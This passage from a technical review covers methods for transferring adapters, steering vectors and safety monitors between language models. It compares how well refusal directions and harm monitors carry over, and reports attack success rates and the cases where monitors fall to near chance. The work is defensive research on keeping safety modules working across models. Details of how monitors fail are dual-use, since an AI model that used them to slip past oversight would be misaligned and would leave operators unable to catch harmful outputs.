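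The table gives average accuracy on eight sets of commonsense questions after the update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5. DoRA is a variant of LoRA, and bottleneck adapters are small trainable modules inserted between the parts of each layer.

| Type of adapter | Ordinary adapter, copied | Trans-PEFT adapter, copied | Fresh adapter on the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 69.1% | 84.3% | 85.1% |
| Bottleneck adapter | 76.8% | 85.8% | 87.1% |
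| DoRA | 55.2% | 85.9% | 87.8% |

The performance of ordinary adapters after copying varied widely by task. The copied LoRA adapter scored 83.8% on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, slightly above the fresh adapter's 82.3%. On BoolQ, which has only yes-or-no questions, it scored 18.1%, far below chance, which suggests that the model had stopped answering in the expected form. A copied programming adapter matched a fresh one on the HumanEval test (75.6% and 75.0%), but a copied mathematics adapter scored 40.0% on school problems, against 84.9% for a fresh one. Success on one test is therefore weak evidence that a copied adapter works in general.

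Trans-PEFT raised the school mathematics score to 84.6%, which shows that the copied adapter no longer did serious damage. The main results don't include the new model without an adapter, so they don't show how much of this score came from the adapter rather than from Qwen2.5 itself.

The method changes how the adapter is trained, so it can't work on adapters that have already been trained. Gu and colleagues say it also doesn't extend to a base model that has been retrained from scratch, such as in the change from Llama 2 to Llama 3.

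In *CAR-LoRA*, Khan, Tan and colleagues (2026) treat resistance to mild changes in the base model as something LoRA adapters have without special training, which seems to contradict the results above. But they simulated updates by training the base further on instruction datasets, with changes confined to a rank-64 adapter. The developers of Qwen2.5 probably changed far more than that. The two sets of results are compatible if ordinary adapters tolerate small updates and fail on large ones.

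Compressing the base model caused more trouble in Khan and colleagues' tests. A LoRA adapter trained on the full-precision Llama-3.1-8B scored 38.9% on school mathematics, but only 21.9% when used with an 8-bit version of the model and 16.3% with a 4-bit version. An adapter trained for the 8-bit model scored 38.5%, so the compressed model could still learn the task. Their solution, which loosely resembles Trans-PEFT, is to compress the base in a randomly chosen way at each stage of training so that the adapter can't depend on the exact weights of one version.

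These losses are surprisingly large compared with the small effect of 8-bit quantization on Duan's monitors. Adapters and monitors are different kinds of module, so an operator shouldn't assume that an adapter will work on a compressed host just because a monitor still does.

### A retrained base of the same shape

When a developer trains a new model from scratch with the same architecture, the old update still has the right dimensions, but it changes the wrong units. One remedy, known as re-basin, is to find which units in the two models correspond and reorder the update to match. Rinaldi and colleagues call their version TransFusion.

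TransFusion pairs units in the two base models whose weights are most alike. Attention needs extra care because its units belong to separate heads, and mixing units from different heads would change what the model computes. The method therefore pairs whole heads first, by comparing their singular values, which measure the strength of a matrix's main directions and don't depend on the order of its units. It then pairs the units within each head. The resulting reordering π gives

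updated new model = new base + α × π(old update)

where α sets the strength. The researchers need to find π only once for each pair of base models, and can then reuse it for any number of updates. They need no data, since π depends only on the weights.

The main tests used two versions of the image model CLIP with the same architecture but different training data. Adding the old update directly lowered accuracy by 7.6 points on satellite images and 22.0 points on house numbers. With reordering, accuracy rose by 5.0 and 3.6 points. Reordering avoided the damage, but a later paper from the same group shows that it transferred little of the skill. On another pair of CLIP models, TransFusion raised average accuracy over five tasks from 54.4% to 55.7%, while fine-tuning the new model reached 94.7%.

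That paper, Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models*, takes another approach, called GradFix. It leaves the units where they are and deletes the parts of the update that seem harmful. The researchers run a few labelled examples through the new model and calculate, for each weight, whether raising or lowering it would reduce the error. Each example gets one vote. GradFix keeps a change from the old update only if it goes in the direction that won the vote:

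kept change = old change if its sign matches the vote, otherwise 0

If the votes are right, a small enough step in the remaining directions should reduce the error on the new model. But GradFix can't move a change to another unit. In the two-unit example, it could delete the unwanted (2, 0) but not produce the (0, 2) that model B needs. It works in large networks because many changes will have the right sign even when the units don't correspond.

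With one labelled image per class, GradFix raised average accuracy from 54.4% to 64.5%, compared with 59.9% for training the new model directly on the same images. The method also worked on language models, moving updates for five sentence-comparison tasks from T5 v1.1 to FLAN-T5. With 50 examples per class, GradFix scored 58.5%, compared with 42.1% for plain addition and 89.4% for full fine-tuning. FLAN-T5 is an instruction-tuned T5 model, so the two may have more in common than models trained from separate random starts.

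It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the old update. Rinaldi and colleagues also tried keeping only the size of each old change and taking every sign from the new model's vote. This discards the old update's direction, but it scored 64.2% on the image tasks, almost the same as GradFix. Random signs gave no improvement. Much of the useful information may therefore come from the labelled examples. Testing the voted signs with changes of equal size would show what the old update contributes, but the comparison doesn't include that test.

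Kawamoto, Endo and Kera (2025), in *Cross-Model Transfer of Task Vectors via Few-Shot Orthogonal Alignment*, used labelled examples to learn a rotation for each layer's old update. A rotation can mix units as well as reorder them. They used 100 images from each of eight datasets, plus altered copies. Adding the old updates unchanged gave an average accuracy of 51.5%, and rotating them first raised it to 71.9%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same images reached 72.9%, so moving the old updates did not improve accuracy over starting again. It did keep the eight skills as separate modules, which an operator could add or remove one at a time.

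### A base of another size or architecture

Padding an old update with zeros makes it fit a wider model but still puts the changes in arbitrary places. Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, instead match what the two models compute. Their method, Theseus, runs the same inputs through both base models and finds, for each weight matrix, the rotations that best turn the old model's activations into the new model's. This is the Procrustes method that Shire and Kim tried on monitors, extended to models of different widths. The new update is

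new update = R<sub>out</sub> × old update × R<sub>in</sub>ᵀ

R<sub>in</sub> is the rotation for the activations entering the matrix, and R<sub>out</sub> is the rotation for those leaving it. Read from right to left, the formula converts the new model's activations to the old coordinates, applies the old update there, and converts the result to the new coordinates. For models A and B above, R<sub>in</sub> would swap the two hidden units, turning (2, 0) into (0, 2).

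Rinaldi and colleagues moved updates for eight image tasks to a wider CLIP model, using up to 1,600 images per task to find the rotations. Average accuracy rose from 58.8% to 69.5%. Padding the updates with zeros instead gave 58.5%, and fine-tuning the new model gave 90.4%. They also moved updates for language tasks from T5-3B to the smaller T5-Large, then trained a simple classifier on each model's output. With 20 batches of data, the transferred update raised accuracy from 57.9% to 79.9%. With 100 batches, the gain was only about four points because the classifier also did well without the update.

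Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*, argue that Theseus matches the wrong quantity on the output side. In ordinary gradient descent, each training step changes a weight matrix by

change = −η × gᵀx

where x is the activation entering the matrix, g is the gradient at its output (how the error would respond to a change there), and η is the learning rate. An update is the sum of many such products. Their method, BiCo, therefore uses activations to find the input rotation and gradients to find the output rotation.

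With 100 images per task, BiCo scored 76.5% on a similar transfer to a wider model, against 53.8% for padding and 92.9% for fine-tuning. Theseus scored 61.5% in Son and colleagues' tests. Its developers reported about twice as large a gain with a similar number of images, perhaps partly because they tuned the update's strength on validation data and Son and colleagues did not. A separate test with 100 images and two models of the same shape supports the argument for gradients more directly. Replacing the output-side gradients with activations reduced accuracy from 79.7% to 69.0%.

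BiCo also moved updates to a model that was both wider and deeper, by pairing each new layer with the old layer at about the same relative depth. The paper's individual scores average 73.0% before the transfer and 83.2% after it, compared with 94.7% for fine-tuning. (The printed average before the transfer, 70.3%, doesn't match the individual scores and makes the gain look larger.)

The table compares these methods by recovered lift, with fresh fine-tuning as the benchmark. The models and amounts of data differ between rows, so the ranking is only approximate.

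| Method and test | New model alone | Plain or padded addition | Transferred update | Fresh fine-tuning | Recovered lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion, images, same shape | 54.4% | 54.8% | 55.7% | 94.7% | 3% |
| GradFix, images, same shape | 54.4% | 54.8% | 64.5% | 94.7% | 25% |
| GradFix, language, same shape | 43.5% | 42.1% | 58.5% | 89.4% | 33% |
| Theseus, images, wider model | 58.8% | 58.5% | 69.5% | 90.4% | 34% |
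| BiCo, images, wider model | 57.7% | 53.8% | 76.5% | 92.9% | 54% |

Plain addition looks harmless in the first four rows partly because the researchers chose α on validation data. If an update is useless, the best α is close to zero, which leaves the new model almost unchanged. When Son and colleagues added updates at full strength, the average fell.

BiCo and GradFix need labelled examples of the task to compute gradients on the new model. For a safety adapter, these would be harmful requests paired with suitable refusals. An operator who has these examples could train a new adapter instead, so transfer is worthwhile only if it needs much less data or computing time, or gives a better result.

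### Cross-LoRA and the choice of score

In *Cross-LoRA*, Xia, Liao and colleagues (2025) claim much better results for language models without using any data. They break the corresponding weight matrices of the old and new models into their main directions, align the two sets, and project the LoRA adapter onto the result. This takes less than 20 minutes on one graphics card.

The paper tested adapter transfer on four models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, using four sets of multiple-choice questions. It reports that transferred adapters improved accuracy by an average of 0.85% over the plain model, compared with 0.98% for adapters trained on the new model. Averaging the 16 individual results gives 0.67% and 1.32% instead. By either calculation, training a new adapter improved accuracy very little, so matching it was easy. Two of the 16 results account for most of the improvement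 from transfer.

The method's equations also give reason to doubt that it converts the old update to the new model's coordinates. The alignment step looks for a matrix that turns the old model's main directions into the new model's. An exact solution always exists, so the "aligned" directions are simply those of the new model. The projection then keeps whatever part of the old update lies along them. As in the two-unit example, filtering a change doesn't move it to the right unit. The formula as printed also works only if the two matrices have the same shape, so the software presumably does something more.

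Ramp Labs, the research group of the financial software company Ramp, tested a version of Cross-LoRA on tasks where fine-tuning makes a larger difference. It moved adapters to Qwen3-8B and measured average accuracy on 14 sets of questions. The plain model scored 0.667, the transferred adapters 0.685 and fresh LoRA adapters 0.795. Papers on adapter transfer often report retention, which divides the transferred score by the fresh one:

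retention = 0.685 / 0.795 = 86%

This sounds like a success, but the plain model with no adapter has a retention of 0.667 / 0.795, or 84%. Recovered lift subtracts the plain model's score first:

recovered lift = (0.685 − 0.667) / (0.795 − 0.667) = 0.018 / 0.128 = 14%

The transferred adapters achieved about a seventh of what fresh training would have. Retention is a poor measure of transfer when the model already does the task well without the adapter, as modern models usually do on easy benchmarks.

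Recovered lift has the opposite weakness. It is unreliable when a fresh adapter barely improves on the plain model, because the calculation then divides by a number close to zero and small chance differences can change the result greatly. In one of the Cross-LoRA tests, a fresh adapter raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 80.0% to 80.2%, so a transferred adapter that answered a few more questions correctly by luck could have shown a recovered lift of 100% or more. Reports of a transfer should therefore give the scores for the plain model, the fresh adapter and the transferred adapter.

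### PorTAL: one task code for several models

Ramp Labs' *PorTAL*, a company study from July 2026, avoids translating a finished adapter. It stores each task in a form that doesn't belong to any one model and generates a new adapter for each base. The system has three parts:

- A task code of 256 numbers for each task.
- A shared decoder, a network that turns the task code and a layer's identity into a small adapter of a standard width.
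- An alignment for each base model, consisting of matrices that convert the standard adapter to the dimensions of that model, and a short code for each of its layers.

For a layer of a particular base, the two LoRA matrices are

A = Â × P<sub>in</sub> and B = P<sub>out</sub> × B̂

The decoder produces Â and B̂, and the alignment supplies P<sub>in</sub> and P<sub>out</sub>. Ramp Labs trained all three parts on Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B together. To move to a new base, it froze the task codes and the decoder and trained only a new alignment, using up to 2,000 labelled examples from each of the 14 tasks.

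| New base | Plain model | PorTAL | Fresh LoRA | Recovered lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.667 | 0.792 | 0.795 | 98% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.595 | 0.767 | 0.778 | 94% |

The Gemma result is more striking because Gemma has a different developer, architecture and tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens). But PorTAL did worse than average on some tasks, recovering only about 42% of the lift on OpenBookQA, 57% on WinoGrande and 61% on HellaSwag. A higher-capacity decoder didn't fix this, and Ramp Labs thinks the tasks competed with one another during training.

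The comparison between PorTAL's 98% and Cross-LoRA's 14% is uneven because only PorTAL's alignment was trained on labelled examples of the tested tasks, with the same maximum number per task as the fresh adapters. Ramp Labs did give its version of Cross-LoRA activations from the new model, which the original method doesn't use. The result shows that regenerating an adapter with task data works much better than translating one without it. However, the alignment could have learned a good deal from the examples, so we can't conclude that most of the skill comes from the task code.

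Two results help to separate these possibilities. Training the whole system from scratch on Qwen3-8B gave 0.785, about the same as the transferred version's 0.792, so reusing the codes and decoder did no harm but added little when data was plentiful. Reuse did help with less data. PorTAL reached an accuracy of about 0.77 with 500 examples per task, while fresh LoRA adapters needed about 1,000. Halving the data is useful, but it is a much smaller reduction than the 98% figure suggests. A stricter control would train the alignment with random task codes and an untrained decoder.

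The most valuable experiment for safety modules would be to train the alignment on ordinary tasks, then use it to transfer a task it wasn't trained on. If this worked, a company could align each new base model once, using harmless data, and then move its safety module across. Ramp Labs trained the alignment on all 14 tasks at once, so its results don't show whether this is possible.

### From task skills to safety

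All the transfers above involve task skills, and most of the language tests are multiple-choice or classification. None of them tests whether a transferred module makes a model refuse harmful requests. SafeGene reused a safety adapter, but only on fine-tunes of the checkpoint it came from.

High scores on these tasks might not carry over to safety. PorTAL's tests compare the probabilities that the model gives to a few fixed answers, so the model never writes its own. A safety adapter has to work on open-ended answers and on requests that attackers have disguised, without affecting harmless requests. An adapter that recovered 94% of the gain in accuracy on science questions could still miss a whole class of attacks. Similarly, the copied Qwen adapter did well on one test and collapsed on another.

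A new release also usually has its own safety training. Suppose it complies with 5% of harmful requests and a fresh safety adapter would reduce this to 4%. Recovered lift would then be measured against a gain of only one percentage point. The greater danger is that a badly placed update damages the new model's existing refusals, as plain addition damaged some of the image models.

A developer can also keep the safety data and the training recipe and train a new module for each base model, instead of moving the weights. The data is text, so it doesn't depend on a model's width or the order of its units. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to pass on the behaviour of a safer model, using only the text of its answers. The module, called a policy patch, is a set of 50 artificial tokens placed before every prompt, each a list of trained numbers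 rather than a word. For Llama-2-7B, the patch adds 0.003% to the number of parameters, and the model's own weights stay fixed.

Training takes two stages. The patch first learns to make the old model imitate the safer model's answers, then learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the safer model's answer marked as preferred over the old model's. Arif and colleagues discard pairs in which the two answers are about equally risky or the preferred one is still unsafe. The first stage alone kept the text fluent but improved safety only slightly, while the second alone improved safety but made the writing worse. On prompts designed to provoke toxic text, the patched Llama 3 8B produced much less of it than the original, while a plain instruction to "generate safe responses" had a marginal effect.

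The patch is no more portable than a LoRA adapter, so each base model needs its own. But the safer model used to make the patch can come from another family. In one set of tests, the researchers used a safer version of Aya-23 to make patches for Llama 2 and Llama 3. They intend patches mainly as a stopgap until a model's developer releases a new version, but the same procedure could use an old, well-tested model as the reference for patching a new base.

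Xia and colleagues describe a similar earlier method for task adapters, Trans-LoRA. The old model and its adapter generate artificial examples, and the new model trains a fresh adapter on them. This helps when the original data is no longer available, for instance for privacy reasons, but training takes about as long as it did the first time. The artificial examples may also fail to represent the original data. For safety data, they could leave out rare kinds of attack, and the new adapter would also learn to refuse any harmless requests that the old system wrongly refused.

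## Moving steering vectors and monitors to other model families

A steering vector or monitor should be easier to move than an adapter, because it works on activations at a few points in the host model and doesn't change the weight matrices. But an operator can't simply copy one to an unrelated model, even one of the same width. When Bakker and Louizos moved ordinary monitors between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same width and number of layers, the monitors did no better than chance.

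Some researchers work around this by fitting a map from one model's activations to the other's. Bakker and Louizos instead describe each text in a way that doesn't depend on coordinates.

### Fitting a map between two models

Researchers fit a map much as Duan did to repair monitors after an update, by running the same unlabelled prompts through both models. They look for a matrix A and a constant list of numbers p such that, for every prompt,

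new model's activation ≈ A × old model's activation + p

Fitting finds the A and p that minimize the average error. A has one row for each coordinate of the new model and one column for each coordinate of the old one, so the two models can have different widths.

Suppose the old model's stream has two numbers, the new model's has three, and the map turns (x, y) into (y, x, 0.5x + 4). The old model's activations average (3, 1) on harmful prompts and (1, 1) on harmless ones, and the difference, (2, 0), is its refusal direction. The map turns these averages into (1, 3, 5.5) and (1, 1, 4.5), and their difference, (0, 2, 1), is the steering vector for the new model. The constant 4 cancels in the subtraction, so only A matters for a direction.

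A monitor needs a map in the opposite direction, from the new model's activations to the old coordinates.

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, proposed that a linear map can convert one model's activations into another's when the models share a tokenizer and learned from the same data. They tested this on Gemma-2 2B and 9B, matching layers at a similar relative depth. The models' activations have 2,304 and 3,584 dimensions, so the map's matrix has about 8.3 million entries. For base models, they fitted it on activations from ten million tokens of text.

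Steering vectors computed on the 2B model were mapped to the 9B model and tested on multiple-choice questions about behaviour, including one on whether the model would agree that it could reach its goals better by working in secret. On most tasks, the mapped vectors changed the 9B model's preferences in much the same way as vectors computed on the 9B model itself. A mapped vector also behaved like one computed on the 9B model in a small test of refusal, with 15 samples at each steering strength.

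Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) got less even results with the same two models in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. They transferred vectors that make a model answer in another European language. The transferred vectors worked about as well as native ones for some languages and poorly for others, with few in between.

Chen and colleagues also measured how much information a map loses. They fed mapped activations from the 2B model into the later layers of the 9B model, which raised the 9B model's error in predicting the next token by 39%. Mapping in the other direction raised the 2B model's error by only 8%. A map can't supply information that the larger model uses but the smaller one doesn't compute.

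This asymmetry favours monitors when the new model is larger, because the map then only has to translate the large model's activations into the small model's coordinates. In Chen and colleagues' tests on two small Pythia models, a monitor trained on the 70-million-parameter model worked about as well on the 160-million-parameter model as one trained on the larger model itself.

### Maps between families

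Bello and colleagues left transfer between families as an open question. They saw the tokenizer as a major obstacle because two models that split text differently have no matching tokens to compare. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing only the activations at the end of each prompt, when both models have processed the whole text.

In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) mapped activations between seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They fitted maps for all 42 ordered pairs, using a set of only 1,030 training conversations. Their method, MATCHA, estimates the activations at each layer of the new model from a weighted mix of activations from all the old model's layers. The weights in the mix depend on the prompt, and a small nonlinear network then helps convert the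 result into the new model's coordinates.

Most earlier methods paired each layer with one counterpart at about the same relative depth. On a retrieval test between models of similar size, MATCHA scored 0.83, compared with 0.73 with layers fixed by relative depth. Restricting MATCHA to one old layer for each new layer worsened every retrieval score, so the layer a module was built for may have no exact counterpart in another model. Sudakov and colleagues also moved a steering vector and a monitor for hallucinations (invented facts), and both transferred better with MATCHA than with simpler maps.

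Narmeen Oozeer and colleagues also used a nonlinear map in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (2025), an early study of moving steering vectors between models. Bello and colleagues describe its results for linear maps as mixed or negative. They also point out that Oozeer and colleagues trained the map on the same data they used to compute the steering vectors, which makes it harder to tell what the map transferred.

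### Carrying a direction over or rebuilding it

A flexible map might produce the new model's own refusal direction without transferring anything from the old model. If half the prompts used to fit the map are harmful, the new model's activations will vary strongly along its refusal direction. A map trained to reproduce those activations will learn to produce outputs along that direction, perhaps for almost any input. The resulting steering vector would work, but the operator could have computed it from the same prompts without the old model.

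Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) raised this objection and found evidence for it in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*. They fitted linear maps between transformers and models with other architectures, such as Falcon-Mamba-7B, which carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. When they passed random directions from one model through a map, the resulting directions had a cosine similarity of up to 0.515 with the other model's refusal direction. Unrelated directions would have a cosine near zero, so the map itself had created much of the similarity.

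They therefore repeated the transfer with the Procrustes method, which can only rotate or reflect the activations. It finds the matrix R that minimizes

‖R × old activations − new activations‖, with RᵀR = I

A rotation R, which satisfies RᵀR = I, preserves all lengths and angles. Unlike a general linear map, it can't bring different directions closer together, so at most one direction in the old model can map exactly onto the new model's refusal direction.

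Bosco and Srinivasan trained harm monitors on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and rotated them into Falcon-Mamba. They held out one of eight XSTest prompt categories at a time, fitted the monitors and the rotation on the other seven, and tested on the held-out category. The rotated monitors had a mean AUROC of 0.95, the same as monitors trained on Falcon-Mamba itself. In the hardest category, discrimination, the scores were 0.75 and 0.78.

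The control used rotations fitted on mismatched pairs, in which the two activations came from different prompts. In an easier test on Falcon-Mamba, this reduced AUROC from 1.00 to 0.33. Llama's monitor also reached 1.00 on two more architectures, RWKV-6 and Zamba2, compared with 0.43 and 0.52 for the mismatched control.

These results are good evidence that the models arrange prompts in similar ways, but they don't fully answer the objection. A rotation can turn any single direction into any other, and Bosco and Srinivasan fitted theirs on both harmful and harmless prompts. Lining up these two groups across the models reduces the fitting error, so the refusal directions may match for that reason alone. The mismatched pairs probably mixed harmful prompts with harmless ones, which would destroy this grouping as well as any finer correspondence. Pairing each harmful prompt with a different harmful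 prompt would be a better control.

They also argue, incorrectly, that if the map had merely found the new model's own refusal direction, the transferred monitor would not do well and badly on the same categories as the new model's own monitor. It would, because both monitors would use nearly the same direction.

### Strengthening refusal with a transferred direction

Bosco and Srinivasan tested whether a transferred direction could make a model refuse by adding it to Falcon-Mamba's activations on disguised harmful requests. The attack success rate fell from 97.0% to 28.5% with Llama's direction and to 29.5% with Mistral's. In separate tests with a different set of layers, Falcon-Mamba's own direction lowered the rate more, from 98.0% to 5.0% on one type of attack.

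These transfers used the flexible map rather than the rotation, so the objection applies in full. As a control, the researchers passed a random direction through the same map, and it did not defend the model. However, they had first removed the part of that direction that lay along Falcon-Mamba's refusal direction. The objection is about exactly that part, so a useful control would have left it in.

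Transfer from Falcon-Mamba to the transformers helped little. Bosco and Srinivasan attribute this to adding the direction to the residual stream, but another of their experiments suggests the problem is where they measured it. On Falcon-Mamba, a direction measured in a layer's output, before the model adds that output to the residual stream, reduced attack success to 6% whether they added the direction to the output or to the stream. A direction measured in the residual stream made the model produce broken text. An operator may therefore have to find a suitable place to measure the direction in each new architecture.

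Steering a new model toward refusal also works only if the model already has refusal behavior to strengthen. Codestral-Mamba-7B, a programming model with little safety training, represented harmful and harmless prompts so differently that a monitor could separate them perfectly. Yet adding its own refusal direction never made it refuse, and stronger steering only garbled its answers.

Steering may not be worth moving if a monitor transfers well. In Bosco and Srinivasan's main defence, the system steers the model only when a monitor flags the prompt. This worked no better than returning a fixed refusal whenever the same monitor flagged a prompt.

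### Tests on models that call tools

In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) fitted their maps only on harmless prompts, which makes it much harder for the maps to learn the new model's refusal direction. They studied models that can operate software by proposing tool calls. In one test, a user asks the model to reject job candidates from low-income neighbourhoods. A response counts as unsafe if it includes a valid tool call that advances the harmful request, even if its text is a refusal.

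Bonás and colleagues computed a direction for unsafe calls in a small model. They weighted each prompt's activation by how often the model answered that prompt with an unsafe call, relative to the model's average rate. They then ran 1,024 harmless prompts through the small model and a larger one from the same family, reduced each model's activations to 256 main directions, and fitted a linear map from the small model's reduced activations to the larger model's. They used this map to transfer the unsafe-call direction and subtracted the result from the larger model's activations.

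Steering reduced the share of unsafe responses from 48.4% to 13.0% on Llama-3.1-70B and from 18.6% to 10.9% on Ministral-3-14B, while accuracy on harmless tool tasks changed by less than one percentage point. Qwen3.5-27B made almost no unsafe calls before steering, leaving no basis for choosing a steering strength to reduce them.

The transfer to Llama worked even though the map was crude. The map used 256 directions, which captured only 42% of the squared length of the small model's direction, so the other 58% was lost before the transfer. A map can apparently preserve a useful effect without reproducing the direction closely.

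It is less clear what the mapped direction represents. The table compares it with other directions added to Llama-3.1-70B at the same layer and strength.

| Direction | Change in unsafe responses, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Mapped from Llama-3.1-8B | −35.2 |
| Computed on Llama-3.1-70B | −29.9 |
| For making any tool call | −28.4 |
| Computed from shuffled labels | −17.6 |
| Weights of a monitor for unsafe calls | −14.8 |
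| Random (three tried) | Within 1.7 of zero |

The mapped direction did slightly better than the one computed on the larger model, and random directions had almost no effect. But a direction computed from shuffled labels gave half the reduction in unsafe tool calls, even though those labels carry little information about which requests led to unsafe calls. When the sign was reversed so that steering increased unsafe calls, the shuffled-label direction had a larger effect than the mapped one. A direction for making any tool call also gave most of the reduction on Llama, and on Ministral it reduced unsafe calls more than the mapped direction did. Part of the benefit may come from making the model less willing to call tools in these scenarios, though it still used them normally in the harmless tests.

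The measured size of the effect also depends on which model labels the responses. Bonás and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.5 to label all 952 Llama-3.1-70B responses that contained a relevant call, and the two sets of labels differed on 59% of them. The reduction was 38.6 points with Claude's labels and 12.4 with Grok's. The researchers had no human labels to determine which set was more accurate.

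All three transfers were between models of different sizes in the same family. They show that a map learned from harmless text can transfer a safety direction to a model almost nine times as large, but none of them was between families, such as from Llama to Qwen.

### Monitors based on angles

Bakker and Louizos avoid fitting a map. They choose a fixed set of example texts, called anchors, and describe each new text by how far its activations point away from those of each anchor:

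angle = arccos(u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖))

Here u is the activation for the new text and v is the activation for an anchor. With 600 anchors, every text becomes a list of 600 angles, whatever the model's width. Each position in the list corresponds to the same anchor in every model, so a monitor trained on these lists can take them as input from any model.

The angles also stay the same if the coordinates rotate. For example, a text with the activation (2, 1) is at angles of about 27° and 63° to anchors at (1, 0) and (0, 1). A quarter turn moves the text to (−1, 2) and the anchors to (0, 1) and (−1, 0), but the angles don't change. Real models are not exact rotations of one another, so the method works only if the angles between texts and anchors are similar across models.

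An operator would normally have to decide which layer of the new model corresponds to a given layer of the old model. Bakker and Louizos avoid this by joining the activations from all layers into one list before they measure the angles. Monitors that used a single layer did not do consistently better.

The test used six Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered prompts from BeaverTails and from Toxic-chat, a set of real conversations, and Llama Guard labelled the answers safe or unsafe. The monitor had to predict the label from the model's activations. For each new host, the researchers chose the monitor from the other five models that transferred best among those five models, so the choice required no labels from the new host.

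| AUROC | BeaverTails | Toxic-chat |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary monitor, same model | 0.965 | 0.886 |
| Angle monitor, same model | 0.949 | 0.875 |
| Angle monitor, moved within the six models | 0.864 | 0.836 |
| Moved to OLMo-3-7B | 0.792 | 0.876 |
| Moved to Gemma-3-12B | 0.630 | 0.726 |
| Moved to GPT-OSS-20B | 0.575 | 0.669 |

Describing texts by angles reduced the monitor's performance only slightly on the same model. A monitor moved to another of the six models kept 81% of its AUROC above chance on BeaverTails and 90% on Toxic-chat. The loss was larger when Bakker and Louizos measured the share of unsafe answers caught at a false-positive rate of 10%, which is closer to how an operator would use a monitor.

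The last three rows are a harder test because the monitors' developers used no models from those families. The monitors worked well on OLMo for Toxic-chat but were much less useful on Gemma and GPT-OSS. The BeaverTails figures are very uncertain, with a standard error of 0.126 for GPT-OSS, because these newer models gave unsafe answers to only 1.0% to 4.8% of the prompts, or roughly two to ten in a test set of 200.

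On other tasks, the failures don't simply follow family boundaries. Monitors that predicted the correct answers to trivia questions transferred to GPT-OSS with an average AUROC of 0.944. Monitors that predicted whether a mathematics solution would be correct scored 0.524 on the same model, close to chance. A monitor trained on GPT-OSS itself scored about 0.785 on the mathematics task, so the model did represent the information, but in a form the transferred monitor could not detect. GPT-OSS was the only mixture-of-experts model (one that sends each token through only some of its parts) in the mathematics tests, which may have contributed to the failure.

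Transfer can also fail within a family. Every monitor moved to Llama-3.2-3B scored near chance on a two-choice version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, although that model's own monitor worked well. Llama-3.2-3B was the least accurate of the six models on this test, and across the trivia tests, monitors generally transferred worse to less accurate models. The size gap between models mattered less than the receiving model's accuracy. A trivia monitor moved from a 1B Llama model to a 70B one scored 0.948, compared with 0.960 for the 70B model's own monitor, but transfer from the 70B model to the 1B model was near chance.

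Changing the data as well as the model made transfer less reliable. A monitor trained on BeaverTails scored 0.651 on another model's answers to Toxic-chat prompts, while the reverse transfer scored 0.796. Toxic-chat texts were further from the BeaverTails anchors, which suggests that the anchors need to resemble the conversations the monitor will see. The anchors don't have to be matched perfectly between models. When Bakker and Louizos hid which anchors corresponded and recovered only about a fifth of the matches, the monitors still kept over 90% of their original AUROC.

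Angle monitors also withstood fine-tuning better than ordinary monitors, so they are a reasonable choice for a host model that will change, even if the operator never switches model families.

The safety tests also give limited support for moving monitors because Llama Guard supplied the labels. The moved monitor imitates Llama Guard with less compute but lower accuracy, and Llama Guard already works with any host model.

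### What data the new host must supply

The methods differ in how much an operator needs to know about the new host model, and the operator needs more than the map or the anchors.

| Data from the new host | What an operator can do with it |
|---|---|
| None | Use a text-level guard |
| Activations on unlabelled text | Fit a map, or measure angles to anchors |
| Activations on text known to be harmless | Set a monitor's threshold for a chosen false-positive rate |
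| Labelled prompts or answers | Choose layers by accuracy, and check that the module works |

Steering requires more data than is needed to fit the map. Bonás and colleagues fitted their map on harmless prompts, but they used labelled responses from the larger model to choose the layer. They also tried several strengths on harmful requests and checked each on harmless tool tasks. Bello and colleagues likewise tried various layers and strengths in their refusal test until they found layers that worked in both models.

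Angle monitors need only one unlabelled pass over the anchors, which is much less than the labelled examples PorTAL needs for every task. But operators still need labels to check whether the transfer worked. They could not have told from the unlabelled pass that the mathematics monitor was useless on GPT-OSS.

If labels are scarce, moving a direction from another model may be a better use of them than computing a new one. Bosco and Srinivasan compared the two methods with 4 to 64 labelled prompts on Falcon-Mamba and tested on a kind of harm that those prompts did not cover. With 64 prompts, the direction moved from Llama had an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.87 for the direction computed on Falcon-Mamba. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the Llama direction caught 74.2% of harmful prompts and the Falcon-Mamba direction caught 62.8%. The advantage disappeared when the test prompts resembled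 the labelled ones. The comparison may understate the benefit of transfer, because fitting the map doesn't use the labels, so an operator could add as much unlabelled text as the two models can process.
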